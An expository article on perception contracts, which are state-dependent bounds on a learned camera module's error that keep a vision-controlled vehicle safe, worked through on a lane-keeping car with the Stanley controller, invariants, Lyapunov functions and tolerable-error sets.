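# Learning and refining perception contracts from labeled data

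## How a vision-based control loop works and why its perception part has no specification

A perception contract is a mathematical statement of how large the error in a machine-learned perception system's output can be, in each situation a vehicle can be in, before the vehicle becomes unsafe. Researchers in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines, developed the idea for cars, aircraft and field robots that steer by camera. In such a machine, a perception module usually turns camera images into a few numbers, such as the distance from the center of the lane, and a controller turns those numbers into steering or braking. Control engineers have long had methods for proving a controller safe, but these methods assume that the incoming numbers are right or wrong by a known amount. Nobody knows that amount for a neural network that processes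 images.

Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) compares relying on imperfect perception to driving with an imprecise speedometer. A driver who knows that the speedometer is never off by more than 5 miles per hour can avoid speeding by keeping the reading at least 5 below the limit. A contract for a camera is harder to write because the perception error depends on the car's position, the light and the weather, and the amount of error the car can safely tolerate also varies with position.

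### The loop, part by part

In 2022 Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, described the whole system with one equation:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), g(h(s(x(t), e))))

The true state x(t) holds the vehicle's position, heading and any other physical variables that matter at time step t. The operating conditions e, such as lighting, road surface and the type of lane marking, change the image without being part of the state. The camera s turns a state and a set of conditions into an image p = s(x, e). The perception module h turns the image into an estimate z = h(p), which is a short list of numbers. The controller g uses the estimate to compute an action u = g(z), for instance a steering angle. The dynamics f, which are the vehicle's laws of motion, determine the next state from the current state and the action. The camera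 then takes its next image from that new state.

The controller has access only to z, not to x, so a wrong estimate does harm only through the action it causes. Two estimates that lead to the same steering angle are equally safe, however much they differ.

Hsieh and colleagues write m*(x) for the estimate that a perfect perception module would return in state x. Replacing h(s(x, e)) with m*(x) removes the operating conditions and leaves an ordinary control system, x(t+1) = f(x(t), g(m*(x(t)))), which the older methods can handle.

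Notation varies between papers. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) treats the camera as part of the perception module and writes h(x, e) for both together, while *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses h for the camera alone. Hsieh and colleagues simplify e by holding it constant during a run, but they acknowledge that in a real system the conditions it represents may change over time and some will be unknown.

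### Lane keeping, with numbers

The example that recurs in this work is a small electric car, the Polaris GEM e2, which has to stay in its lane. Hsieh and colleagues ran it in Gazebo, a robotics simulator that also renders the camera images. Its state has three components: the position q along the lane (the paper reuses the letter x for this), the sideways position y of the center of the front axle, and the heading θ. The lane is straight and its center line is y = 0. The car moves by the bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one steerable wheel and the two rear wheels into one fixed wheel:

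q(t+1) = q(t) + v · cos(θ(t) + δ) · ΔT

y(t+1) = y(t) + v · sin(θ(t) + δ) · ΔT

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + (v / L) · sin(δ) · ΔT

The steering angle δ comes from the Stanley controller, a rule from a 2007 paper on autonomous off-road driving:

δ = ψ + arctan(K · d / v), cut off at +δmax and −δmax

The estimate z consists of the cross-track distance d, which measures how far the car is from the lane center, and the heading difference ψ, which measures how far it points away from the lane's direction. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh et al., 2023) defines the signs so that perfect perception gives d = −y and ψ = −θ. In the rule, ψ lines the front wheel up with the lane, and the arctan term adds an angle toward the center line that grows with the distance from it.

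| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| W | lane width | 4 m |
| v | forward speed | 2.8 m/s |
| L | wheelbase | 1.75 m |
| ΔT | time step | 0.1 s |
| K | controller gain | 0.45 |
| δmax | steering limit | 0.61 rad |

Astorga and colleagues use the same car but halve the time step to 0.05 s and also test speeds from 2.5 to 3.0 m/s, so the two studies' numerical results are not directly comparable.

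The perception module h consists of LaneNet, a published lane-detection network, and conventional code that processes its output. LaneNet takes a color image of 512 by 256 pixels, identifies the pixels that belong to lane markings and groups them by line. The code then fits a curve to each line and projects the curves into a bird's-eye view, which yields d and ψ.

Safety requires that |y| never exceed W/2 = 2 m. Since y refers to the middle of the axle, an outer wheel can be over the line in a state that counts as safe.

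Suppose now that the car is 1 m to the left of center (y = 1) and points 0.1 rad, or 5.7°, further left (θ = 0.1). Perfect perception returns d = −1 and ψ = −0.1. One step goes as follows:

δ = −0.1 + arctan(0.45 · (−1) / 2.8) = −0.1 − 0.159 = −0.259 rad

y(t+1) = 1 + 0.28 · sin(0.1 − 0.259) = 0.956 m

θ(t+1) = 0.1 + 0.16 · sin(−0.259) = 0.059 rad

In a tenth of a second, the car has advanced 28 cm, come 4.4 cm closer to the center and turned a little over 2° back toward the lane's direction. With perfect perception, the true heading and the estimated heading difference cancel in the equation for y, leaving only the arctan term. The offset then shrinks by about 4.5 percent per step whatever the heading, as long as the steering stays within its limit. With real perception, the cancellation is incomplete, and any error in ψ changes the direction of travel by the same amount.

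### Why nobody can specify the perception module

The Stanley controller provably keeps the car in its lane when it receives true values, but it sometimes fails to when it relies on LaneNet. Astorga and colleagues report that when the car is near the edge and faces outward, perception often fails and the controller steers the car off the road. The obvious remedy would be to specify what LaneNet must do and verify that it does.

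*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists three inputs that formal verification needs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove. For the car as a whole, the property is |y| ≤ 2. For the perception module, the natural property would be that for every image taken in state x, the estimate is close to m*(x). This is hard to formalize because the images taken in state x are the set of all s(x, e), with e ranging over the operating conditions, and there is no formula for s and no complete list of what belongs in e.

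A 512 by 256 color image is a list of 393,216 numbers. Some of these lists are pictures from a camera 1 m left of the lane center, taken at noon or dawn, on dry or wet asphalt, with fresh paint, worn paint or a truck's shadow across the line. No known set of inequalities on pixel values separates these pictures from the rest. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) gives the example of "road strongly bends to the right", which any driver understands but which is in practice impossible to write as a constraint on pixels. Astorga and colleagues also say it is impossible to formally describe the images for a given true state, and Hsieh and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to prove anything mathematically about s.

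*Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai et al., 2018) goes further and argues that tasks that imitate human perception are very hard, if not impossible, to specify. That seems right for recognizing a pedestrian, since even the correct answer is hard to define. Lane keeping is less difficult because geometry determines the correct d and ψ for every state, and only the inputs lack a description.

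Tools for verifying neural networks exist, but they were built for other problems. Many prove local robustness, which means that small changes to the pixels of one given image leave the output nearly unchanged. Such a proof doesn't show that the original output is correct, and it covers none of the other images that belong to the same state. Other tools follow a whole control loop step by step, but they are designed for controllers whose input is a handful of physical variables. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) names Verisig, POLAR and ReachNN among these and notes that none of them applies directly to camera images.

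Some researchers have supplied the missing description of the camera, within limits. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) derives the black-and-white image of a flat object, such as a stop sign or a runway marking, from its known shape and the geometry of the lens. This makes it possible to certify the error of a network that estimates the camera's position and orientation, provided the object is fully in view and the real image differs from the ideal one by no more than a set amount of pixel noise. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) computes upper and lower bounds on the color of every pixel over a continuous range of camera positions. It handles scenes with more than 750,000 elements but needs a finished 3D model of the scene. Akinwande and colleagues train a small image generator on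 simulated camera frames that vary only in a few physical quantities, such as lighting. On an emergency-braking problem with color images, they could decide whether the braking system is safe for over 80 percent of the state space. They add that such a guarantee holds for the real system only as far as the image model is faithful.

All of these replace the unknown function s with a known one. The question is then whether the known function matches the real camera on a real road. That may be answerable for a stop sign against a plain background, but for a highway in the rain it looks about as hard as the original problem of determining which images belong to a state.

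In 2016, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry had instead suggested specifying the behavior of the entire system precisely and accepting only a "likely" specification for the learned part. Perception contracts are a stricter version of this approach. They start from the system-level requirement and work back to the estimates z that are acceptable in each true state x, so the condition on perception doesn't refer to images. Checking whether the real module meets the condition still requires images, and Astorga and colleagues see no way to do this except by testing.

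### Invariants, Lyapunov functions and reachable sets

Working back from the requirement involves proving that the car stays in its lane over many steps, and control theory has standard tools for that.

An invariant is a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. To show that a set is an invariant, it is enough to check that every state in it leads to another state in it after one step. With perfect perception, the set of all car states with |y| ≤ 1.2 m and |θ| ≤ 15° (0.262 rad) is an invariant. In this set, the steering angle never exceeds 0.453 rad, well under the limit, and the offset shrinks by at least 4.4 percent per step, so |y| stays within 1.2 m. At θ = 0.262 rad, the arctan term is at most 0.191 rad in either direction, which is too little to outweigh the heading correction, so the car turns back toward the lane's direction. The same holds at θ = −0.262 rad by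 symmetry. For a given y, a larger θ always produces a larger next θ, so headings between these two values stay between them. The set contains no state with |y| above 2 m, so a car that starts in it never leaves the lane.

Miao and colleagues use a slightly weaker notion, the control invariant set, in which every state has some action that keeps the system inside the set. A proof about a particular car must also show that its controller produces such an action.

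A Lyapunov function V assigns each state a number that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and never increasing as the system moves. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, compare it to a generalized energy, since a system that keeps losing energy comes to rest. For the car, Hsieh and colleagues use V = √(d² + ψ²), which gives an offset of 1 m the same weight as a heading error of 1 rad, or 57°. In the step computed above, V falls from 1.005 to 0.957. Because V does not rise again under perfect perception, that car will never be more than 1.005 m from the center line. The states with V below any fixed level form an invariant, provided V does not increase anywhere among them, so a single Lyapunov function can yield many invariants. A barrier function is related but certifies only one set, chiefly by decreasing at the set's boundary.

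Hsieh and colleagues argue that V does not increase for a car in continuous motion, but they warn that in discrete time the offset can jump past zero and end up larger on the other side. This cannot happen with these constants and perfect perception, because each step removes less than a twentieth of the offset.

The reachable set contains every state the system can be in at a given time, from a given set of starting states. The 2022 survey *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems* describes the task as deciding whether any run from the starting states can reach an unsafe one. If the car starts anywhere between y = 0.9 and y = 1.1 m with θ = 0, again with perfect perception, then after one step y lies between 0.860 and 1.051 m and θ between −0.028 and −0.023 rad. These ranges form a rectangle, but the reachable states are only a thin curve across it, because each starting position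 leads to exactly one heading. Software usually keeps a simple shape such as the rectangle, an over-approximation that contains every reachable state and some unreachable ones. If the rectangle avoids the unsafe states, the car does too, but if it touches them, the result is inconclusive. Inconclusive results are more common over long runs, because each step starts from the previous rectangle and the over-approximation error accumulates. Reachable sets suit tasks with a definite end, such as landing an aircraft, while an invariant covers all future time.

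### What counts as labeled data

A labeled data point for fitting a contract consists of an image, the true state when the camera took it, and the estimate that the perception module returns for the image. The fitting uses only the true values m*(x) and the estimate z, and it leaves the perception network's weights unchanged. For the car in the worked example, the true values are (−1, −0.1). If LaneNet returned (−0.8, −0.15), the error would be 0.2 m in distance and 0.05 rad in heading.

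Hsieh and colleagues sampled states uniformly from |y| ≤ 1.2 m and |θ| ≤ 15°, on roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. A simulator gives the true state exactly and with no extra work. On a real vehicle, the true state has to come from other accurate sensors such as GPS, and their errors are then wrongly counted as errors of the perception module. Existing test sets for a vision system can also be used if they record the true position and heading, which are needed to check the estimate. Ordinary dashcam footage usually doesn't include them.

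## What makes a map from states to estimates a perception contract

A labeled data set records what the perception module returned in some states and under some conditions, while a perception contract covers all states and conditions. The contract assigns to every true state x a set M(x) of estimates, which for the car is a region in the plane of distances d and heading differences ψ. The set has to be large enough to contain whatever the real module returns, and small enough that the car stays safe with any estimate in it.

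### The definition and the safety theorem

Let I be a set of states, none of them unsafe, and let E be a range of operating conditions. Miao and colleagues call M a perception contract if it satisfies two conditions:

Conformance: for every x in I and every e in E, the estimate h(s(x, e)) lies in M(x).

Correctness: for every x in I and every z in M(x), the next state f(x, g(z)) lies in I.

Conformance involves the camera, the network and the weather, while correctness involves only the dynamics and the controller and must hold for every estimate in M(x).

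Conformance and correctness together imply that a vehicle that starts in I, under conditions in E, never leaves I. If the state x(t) is in I, then the estimate z(t) is in M(x(t)) by conformance, and the next state f(x(t), g(z(t))) is in I by correctness. Since x(0) is in I, every later state is too. I contains no unsafe state, so the vehicle never reaches one.

The proof doesn't require the operating conditions to stay constant. Conformance covers every e in E at every state, so the light may change from one frame to the next. But replacing perception with M also allows runs in which the estimate jumps between its noon value and its dawn value every tenth of a second, which no real drive would produce. A car could be safe at noon and safe at dawn even though no single contract covers both, so the absence of a contract doesn't prove that the system is unsafe.

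Hsieh and colleagues stated the two conditions in 2022 as separate definitions. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) combined them, named them conformance and correctness, and defined correctness over whole runs. They specify a set of starting states and a larger set X on which M must conform. M is correct if every run from the starting states meets the requirement, whichever element of M(x) is used as the estimate at each step. This suits their main example, an aircraft that descends toward a runway from 2.3 km away and has to stay inside a series of shrinking boxes. A box narrow enough for touchdown would exclude the aircraft at the start, so they compute the reachable set at each time step and compare it with the box for that time. For lane keeping, the one-step version with a fixed I is enough.

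### Extreme cases

Enlarging M(x) preserves conformance and shrinking it preserves correctness, so either condition alone is easy to satisfy by making M(x) as large or as small as possible.

| M(x) contains | Conformance | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| every possible estimate | always holds | fails if any estimate leads out of I |
| every estimate the module can return in x | holds by definition | holds exactly when some contract exists |
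| the estimates recorded for x in a data set | fails for new states | holds if every recorded estimate is harmless |
| only the true value m*(x) | holds only for perfect perception | holds if I is an invariant under perfect perception |
| nothing | fails | holds vacuously |

To check the largest set numerically, let I be the invariant from the perfect-perception example, with |y| ≤ 1.2 m and |θ| ≤ 15°, and put the car on the left edge of I, at y = 1.2 m with θ = 0. The largest M(x) contains every estimate, including (1.2, 0), which places the car on the wrong side of the lane. Given that estimate, the controller steers 0.19 rad to the left, and y grows to 1.253 m, outside I. The same M(x) is safe at the center of the lane. Because steering is limited to 0.61 rad, no estimate can move a centered and aligned car more than about 16 cm sideways or turn it by more than about 5° in one step. Hsieh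 and colleagues' algorithm therefore returns an infinite radius for any region where it can prove that every estimate is safe. But correctness has to hold in all of I, so the failure at the edge is enough to make this M(x) incorrect.

The smallest map that conforms assigns to each state x the set of all estimates the module can return there. Every contract contains this map, so if it fails correctness, no contract exists for that I and E. But nobody can write it down without a formula for the camera s, and a data set contains only a finite sample of it. Although every training sample conforms if M(x) is just the list of estimates recorded in state x, that list is empty in any unrecorded state. The car's position and heading vary continuously, so a new image will almost never come from exactly a recorded state. A usable contract therefore has to generalize from recorded states to nearby ones.

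If M(x) contains only the true value, correctness reduces to the proof under perfect perception, but any error in the estimate violates conformance. Replacing the true value with the module's average estimate in state x would correct for a constant bias, but conformance would still require that lighting and road type have no effect on the estimate.

Close to the lane center, LaneNet's average error alone can make the Lyapunov function V rise. When it does, Hsieh and colleagues' method returns the empty set, which they score as zero precision. A program that checks only correctness would pass a map that is empty everywhere, because the map contains no estimates that could fail the check. A report that software has verified a candidate contract is therefore of little use without a measure of how many real estimates the contract contains.

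For M to be a perception contract, M(x) must contain every estimate the module can return in state x and must lie inside the tolerable set, the set of all estimates that keep the system in I.

### Sets of estimates and predicates over pairs

Astorga and colleagues write a contract as a predicate, a formula PC(p, z) that is true or false for each pair of a true value p and an estimate z. The corresponding set M(x) = {z : PC(m*(x), z)} contains every estimate z for which the formula is true when p is m*(x), the true value in state x.

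One of their contracts applies to cars that are 0.6 to 1.2 m left of center and point 0.10 to 0.16 rad back toward it. Here y and θ are the true position and heading, while d and ψ are the module's estimates:

if y + θ + d + ψ ≥ 0.163, then y + θ − ψ ≥ 0.859 and y + θ + d + ψ < 0.415

otherwise θ + ψ < 0.132

A perfect estimate has d = −y and ψ = −θ, so the four-term sum and θ + ψ are both zero and the formula is true. For a car at y = 1 and θ = −0.12, the estimate (−0.9, 0.15) also satisfies the formula, with sums of 0.13 and 0.03. The estimate (−0.8, 0.15) doesn't, because the four-term sum rises to 0.23 and y + θ − ψ is only 0.73. This rejected estimate is still safe, because the car would still be heading toward the center and V would still fall. Correctness allows the contract to reject it, since it only requires every accepted estimate to be safe.

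The formula describes a region with straight edges and corners, while Hsieh et al. and Li et al. use a ball around a predicted estimate. A formula like this can follow the data more closely, but a ball is easier to picture and to compute with. Astorga et al. doubt that people could write such formulas by hand, even if they had all the images.

The two forms also differ in what they count as a contract. Astorga and colleagues' definition requires only correctness, and whether the module satisfies the contract is a separate question. So the formula "false", which accepts no estimate, is a perception contract under their definition but not under those of Li and colleagues and of Miao and colleagues, because it fails the conformance they require.

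M also differs from PC in taking the whole state x as its argument instead of only the true value m*(x). Several states can share one true value. For example, states that differ only in the car's speed have the same (d, ψ). Astorga and colleagues call variables like speed latent. They accept an estimate for a true value p only if it preserves the invariant in every state of the invariant that has true value p.

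The Stanley controller shows why this is necessary. Suppose the car is 1 m left of center and points straight ahead, so that the true value is (−1, 0), and the module returns (−1, 0.16). The distance is right, but the heading error makes the car appear to be turning back already, and the controller eases off the correction. With Astorga and colleagues' time step of 0.05 s, the outcome depends on the speed:

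| Speed | arctan(K · d / v) | Steering angle δ | Change in offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m/s | −0.178 rad | −0.018 rad (right) | −2.3 mm |
| 3.0 m/s | −0.149 rad | +0.011 rad (left) | +1.7 mm |

For this pair of true value and estimate, V falls at 2.5 m/s and rises at 3.0 m/s. A predicate that accepted the pair because V falls at the lower speed would also accept it at the higher speed, and the safety proof would no longer hold. A set-valued M can avoid this problem if x includes the speed, since M(x) can then contain the estimate at 2.5 m/s and exclude it at 3.0 m/s. The predicate must apply the strictest limit among all states with the same true value, yet accept every estimate that the module returns in any of them. A contract in predicate form may therefore not exist even when one that depends on speed does.

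In return, a single check covers more situations. Astorga and colleagues describe a car in the rightmost lane of a three-lane road, pointing toward the middle lane. LaneNet detects only two lanes, and the controller holds the car's heading instead of steering right. At low speed the invariant still holds, so a monitor that looks only at the car's state would report no problem. A check against the contract flags the estimate immediately, because the same estimate would lead to a violation of the invariant at a higher speed.

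*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) uses the same relation between states and estimates in the opposite direction. Its inverse perception contracts map an estimate to a set that contains the true value with high probability.

### Is the argument circular?

Li and colleagues' theorem assumes that M conforms on a set X that contains every state the real system can reach. But the reachable states depend on the system's perception errors, and the analysis was meant to determine whether those states are safe. Li and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that X can be a very crude outer bound on the reachable states, and that one can still use the contract to prove a much stronger requirement.

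For the car, finding such a bound requires no knowledge of LaneNet. The car travels 28 cm per step, so after n steps it is at most 0.28 · n meters further to the side than at the start. This bound is too loose to be useful for lane keeping, since it allows the car to be off the road after ten steps, but it gives a set X on which to look for a conforming map.

Their proof supports a stronger reply. It shows by induction that the real state always lies in the reachable set of the system with M in place of perception, and each step uses conformance only at the current state. So it is enough for M to conform on the states that are reachable with M in the loop. Software can compute an outer bound on those states from f, g and M, without any images. Correctness guarantees that the reachable states all meet the requirement, so a map that conforms wherever the requirement is met conforms wherever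 the proof uses it. In all other states, M(x) can be the whole output space, which conforms trivially and can't affect correctness because no run with M in the loop reaches those states. The objection doesn't arise for Miao and colleagues' definition, since both of their conditions refer to the same set I.

So the argument isn't circular, but the crude bound can still fail in practice. A contract fitted to data usually has one simple formula for a large region. If X includes states where perception is very inaccurate, such as when the car is at the lane edge facing outward, the formula may have to produce large sets to cover the errors there, and it may then also produce sets that are too large in states the car does visit. Correctness then fails because of states that a safe car would never enter. Splitting X into smaller regions with separate formulas or choosing a tighter X helps.

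A wide X also requires data from all parts of it. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, bound the error of a learned perception map only in a neighborhood of the training data. They assume a limit on how fast the error changes as the state moves away from a training point, estimate this limit from data, and add a margin. The resulting error bound grows with the distance from the nearest sample and is too loose to be useful far from all samples.

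If M conforms on all of X, it conforms on every part of X, but a high conformance rate over X does not guarantee a high rate on every part, because the rate is an average. If the reachable states make up 5 percent of the sampled ones, M can have a conformance rate of 95 percent over X and still fail to conform in every state the vehicle will visit. In Li and colleagues' landing study, the rate was higher along simulated flights than over the fitting data, but the definition does not guarantee this.

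### What the safety theorem takes for granted

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) distinguishes an abstract guarantee, which concerns a model, from an operational guarantee, which concerns a real machine in its surroundings. The abstract guarantee carries over to the machine only if certain assumptions hold. For perception contracts, the abstract guarantee is correctness, and the theorem's other premises connect it to the vehicle.

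| Premise | Status |
|---|---|
| I contains no unsafe state | provable |
| M satisfies correctness for the model f and the controller g | provable |
| The vehicle starts in I | measurable with accurate sensors |
| The model f allows everything the real vehicle does | measurable on test drives, otherwise assumed |
| The operating conditions stay within E | measurable for known factors, assumed for the rest |
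| The estimate depends only on x and e | can be checked in the software's design |
| M conforms for every x in I and every e in E | measurable on samples, otherwise assumed |

Astorga and colleagues require the model to simulate the real environment, meaning that it permits every move the real vehicle can make, with the same true values. It doesn't have to predict the vehicle's motion exactly. The bicycle model as given permits only one next state for each steering angle, so a real car whose tires slip slightly violates the premise. The usual remedy is to permit a range of next states, for instance by including skidding up to some limit. This makes the premise more believable but correctness harder to prove, because every state in the range has to stay in I.

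Miao and colleagues rely on experts to name the dominant factors in the operating conditions. Li and colleagues' landing analysis uses two factors, the brightness of the ambient light and the angle of the sun. A light sensor could check during a flight whether the brightness is within the range. Dirt on the lens isn't one of the factors, so the theorem applies with a dirty lens only if the estimates still stay inside M(x).

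The premise that the estimate depends only on the present state and conditions holds for LaneNet, which processes one image at a time. It fails for a racing drone that Li and colleagues also study, because the drone estimates its position with a particle filter, an algorithm that combines the current image with earlier ones. The drone can pass through the same point twice in the same fog and get two different estimates, so h(s(x, e)) isn't a single value. Li and colleagues respond by collecting the data along the planned flight path, which makes the histories in the data resemble those in flight. That is sensible, but the estimate still depends on earlier images. For a proof, M(x) would have to cover every history that can lead to x, or the filter's memory would have to become part of the state. Astorga and colleagues list contracts for sequences of images as future work.

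Full conformance is the least secure premise, and premises of this kind often go unstated. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance, published between 2014 and 2024, and labeled each by type. Modeling assumptions received 53.8 percent of the labels, while sensing and perception together received 8.5 percent. Safety was the most common guarantee, yet perception made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety claims than of those behind feasibility or performance claims. The researchers labeled the assumptions manually, and they warn that their broad category for system abstraction may have absorbed some assumptions about perception. Even so, the figures suggest that many safety proofs don't specify how good the perception has to be. A contract at least spells out the assumption for each state, in a form that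 a test can refute.

It remains an assumption in the newest work. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reduces each camera image to a few numbers and bounds their error by an amount that depends on the state. The controller provably respects its safety limits for every error within the bound, but the bound comes from calibration on data.

When conformance is incomplete, the theorem doesn't establish whether the system is safe or unsafe. Li and colleagues simulated 30 landings under conditions for which they had found a correct contract with a conformance rate of 92.4 percent. All 30 met the safety requirement, although one left the computed reachable set, which could not have happened with full conformance. For cruise control, Miao and colleagues used a learned inverse of a contract to correct the estimates while driving. Of 45 scenarios that were unsafe without the correction,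 12 stayed unsafe with it, and the logs contained conformance violations for all 12.

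## How much perception error a controller can tolerate in each state

The definition of correctness doesn't involve images, so engineers can work out what a controller needs from perception before they collect data or choose a network.

### The tolerable set

For a state x in the invariant I, the tolerable set contains every estimate that keeps the system in I for one more step:

T(x) = {z : f(x, g(z)) lies in I}

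A map M satisfies correctness exactly when M(x) is contained in T(x) for every x in I, so T is the largest map that does. Astorga and colleagues define the same set and use it to derive Γ, the largest contract in predicate form. A pair (p, z) of a true value and an estimate belongs to Γ if z is tolerable in every state of the invariant whose true value is p. Every contract in their sense is a subset of Γ.

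Testing a single estimate z in a single state is easy, since it only requires running the controller on z, computing the next state and checking whether that state lies in I. Describing all of Γ is much harder, because the description must hold for every value of speed or other hidden variables compatible with p, and must account for how the controller's code and the sines and arctangents in the dynamics transform the estimate. Astorga and colleagues warn that Γ may not be expressible in a reasonable logic. Researchers therefore look for a simpler set inside Γ, such as the ball that Hsieh and colleagues fit or the set described by the formula that Astorga and colleagues learn.

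### A worked tolerance for the lane-keeping car

Take the electric car with Hsieh and colleagues' constants, 0.9 m left of the center and pointing straight ahead (y = 0.9, θ = 0). Suppose the proof of safety requires that V = √(d² + ψ²), computed from the true values, never increases. Perception affects the next state only through the steering angle δ. With s = sin δ, the next offset is y + 0.28·s and the next heading is 0.16·s, which gives

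V(t+1)² − V(t)² = 0.56·y·s + 0.104·s²

For a car left of center, this is zero or negative as long as s lies between −5.38·y and 0. At y = 0.9 the lower limit is −4.8, and a sine is never below −1, so only the upper limit matters. The car may go straight or steer right as hard as it can, but it must not steer left.

The steering angle is ψ + arctan(0.45·d / 2.8). If the distance estimate is correct, d is −0.9 and the arctan term is −0.144 rad, so the heading-difference estimate may be too high by up to 0.144 rad (8.2°) or too low by any amount. If the heading-difference estimate is correct, the distance estimate may be any value up to zero, so the module could place the car 5 m left of the center or exactly on it. The tolerable set is the region on and below the curve ψ = −arctan(0.45·d / 2.8). It is unbounded on one side of the true value, but the largest circle centered on the true value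 that fits inside it has a radius of only 0.14.

At y = 0.01 m, the same formula requires s to lie between −0.054 and 0. The arctan term is now −0.0016 rad, so the heading-difference estimate may be at most 0.0016 rad (less than a tenth of a degree) too high. At the center, only s = 0 is acceptable, and the tolerable set shrinks to the curve itself, which contains no ball of positive radius.

Hsieh and colleagues also tried a looser condition, that V stay at or below 1.27. From y = 0.9 m, the hardest possible left turn takes the car to y = 1.06 m and θ = 0.092 rad, where V is 1.064. The controller can therefore tolerate any estimate for that one step, including one that locates the car in the wrong lane.

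### How the choice of invariant changes the requirement

Both calculations use the same car, controller and camera, but they preserve different sets of states. Keeping V at or below 1.27 preserves a single set, while never letting V rise preserves every set of the form "V at most c", including sets a centimeter or two across. The first condition is enough for safety, because |y| can't exceed V and the lane edge is at 2 m.

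Astorga and colleagues use a condition in between, with an adjustable threshold ρ:

V(t+1) ≤ max(V(t), ρ)

V may not rise when it is above ρ, and when it is below ρ it may rise only as far as ρ. The next table gives the largest tolerable overestimate of the heading difference, in radians, when the distance estimate is correct. All values use the 0.1 s time step.

| True state | V may not rise | Relaxed, ρ = 1.0 | V at most 1.27 |
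|---|---|---|---|
| y = 0.01 m, θ = 0 | 0.0016 | any | any |
| y = 0.9 m, θ = 0 | 0.144 | 0.503 | any |
| y = 1.2 m, θ = 0 | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.441 |
| y = 1.2 m, θ = 15° outward | 0.217 | 0.217 | 0.355 |

Astorga and colleagues write that an invariant for staying in the lane naturally allows more error in the middle of the lane than at its edge. This is true when V only has to stay below a ceiling. When V may not rise at all, the controller can tolerate more error near the edge than in the middle. The Stanley controller steers back harder the further out the car is, so it takes a larger error to make V rise.

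The relaxed condition is still enough for safety, because by induction V never exceeds the larger of its starting value and ρ. The starting states, with |y| up to 1.2 m and |θ| up to 15°, have V at most 1.23, so with ρ = 1.0 the car stays within 1.23 m of the center. However, the proof no longer shows that the car settles down, since a car that weaves from side to side by almost a meter forever would satisfy the condition.

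### The trouble at the lane center

Hsieh and colleagues first encountered this problem in their results. They divided the states into a grid and measured, for each cell, how often LaneNet's estimate fell inside the largest ball they could prove safe. When V was not allowed to rise, the rate was close to zero in a patch around the lane center, where the car is safest. The rate was low there because the requirement is so strict that LaneNet's average error alone can violate it.

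Changing V to |d| turned the patch into a band along the center line. Changing it to |ψ + arctan(K·d / v)| turned the patch into a diagonal band of states in which the car is off center but already points back at the controller's target angle. In each case the rate dropped where V is near zero. The same diagonal band appeared for a robot that follows rows of corn, which has a different camera network and different dynamics. When Hsieh and colleagues switched to the ceiling of 1.27, the patch around the center disappeared. The remaining bad cells were near the lane edge with the car facing outward, where it is at risk of leaving the lane.

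A car that steers well spends most of its time near the center of the lane, so a safety proof that doesn't hold there covers little of the drive. They argue that this gap matters little because the car is centered and aligned there. That is a reason to think the car is safe near the center, but it doesn't fill the gap in the proof.

Astorga and colleagues measured the effect of ρ on a grid of 40 regions. Raising ρ from 0 to 1.0, with the same images and network, increased the number of regions where every training image satisfied the invariant from 22 to 30. The average time to find a contract for such a region also fell from 577 to 72 seconds with the simpler of their two sets of features.

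The published lane-keeping argument has another gap that none of these conditions closes. The grid and the training data cover headings up to 15°, but a falling V doesn't keep the car within that range. Suppose the car is 0.9 m right of center and points 15° to the left, back toward the center line. An estimate that causes full left steering reduces V from 0.94 to 0.77, so it is tolerable under all three conditions. But the steering also turns the car to 20°, where the contract is undefined and there are no training images. A complete proof would need a grid that covers every state with V up to 1.23, including headings of up to 70°, at which the lane may barely be visible to the camera.

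Using the rectangle |y| ≤ 1.2 m, |θ| ≤ 15° as the invariant avoids this, because preserving the invariant then keeps the car where the data are. The controller can tolerate any estimate when the car is in the middle of the lane. The tolerance is smallest at a corner of the rectangle, with the car 1.2 m right of center and pointing 15° back to the left, where the heading-difference estimate may be at most 0.071 rad (4°) too high. The rectangle looks like the better choice for this car, although a rectangle is not an invariant for every controller.

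### Deriving the weakest assumption automatically

In the lane example, a few lines of algebra give the tolerable set. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) use an algorithm to derive the tolerable sequences of estimates, rather than single estimates, from a finite model. The result is the weakest assumption, meaning that the whole vehicle is safe with any given perception system if and only if that system satisfies the assumption.

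The model is a labeled transition system, which has a finite number of states and named actions that lead from one state to another. The method has six steps.

1. Model the controller and the dynamics together, and leave out the camera and the network. An estimate can then take any value at any time.
2. Check the model under perfect perception. Any violation at this stage comes from the controller or the dynamics, and engineers can fix it there.
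3. Choose the interface alphabet, which is the list of actions the assumption may mention. It can contain the actual positions and the estimates, or the estimates alone.
4. Add an error state for violations of the safety requirement and work backward from it. If a state leads to the error through a move that perception can't influence, such as an update of the vehicle's actual position, that state counts as an error too.
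5. Merge the states that the same sequence of visible actions can lead to. If one of the merged states is an error, the whole group counts as an error, because the sequence doesn't guarantee safety.
6. Permit every sequence that the model can never produce, since it can do no harm, and delete the error state. The remaining machine accepts exactly the safe sequences.

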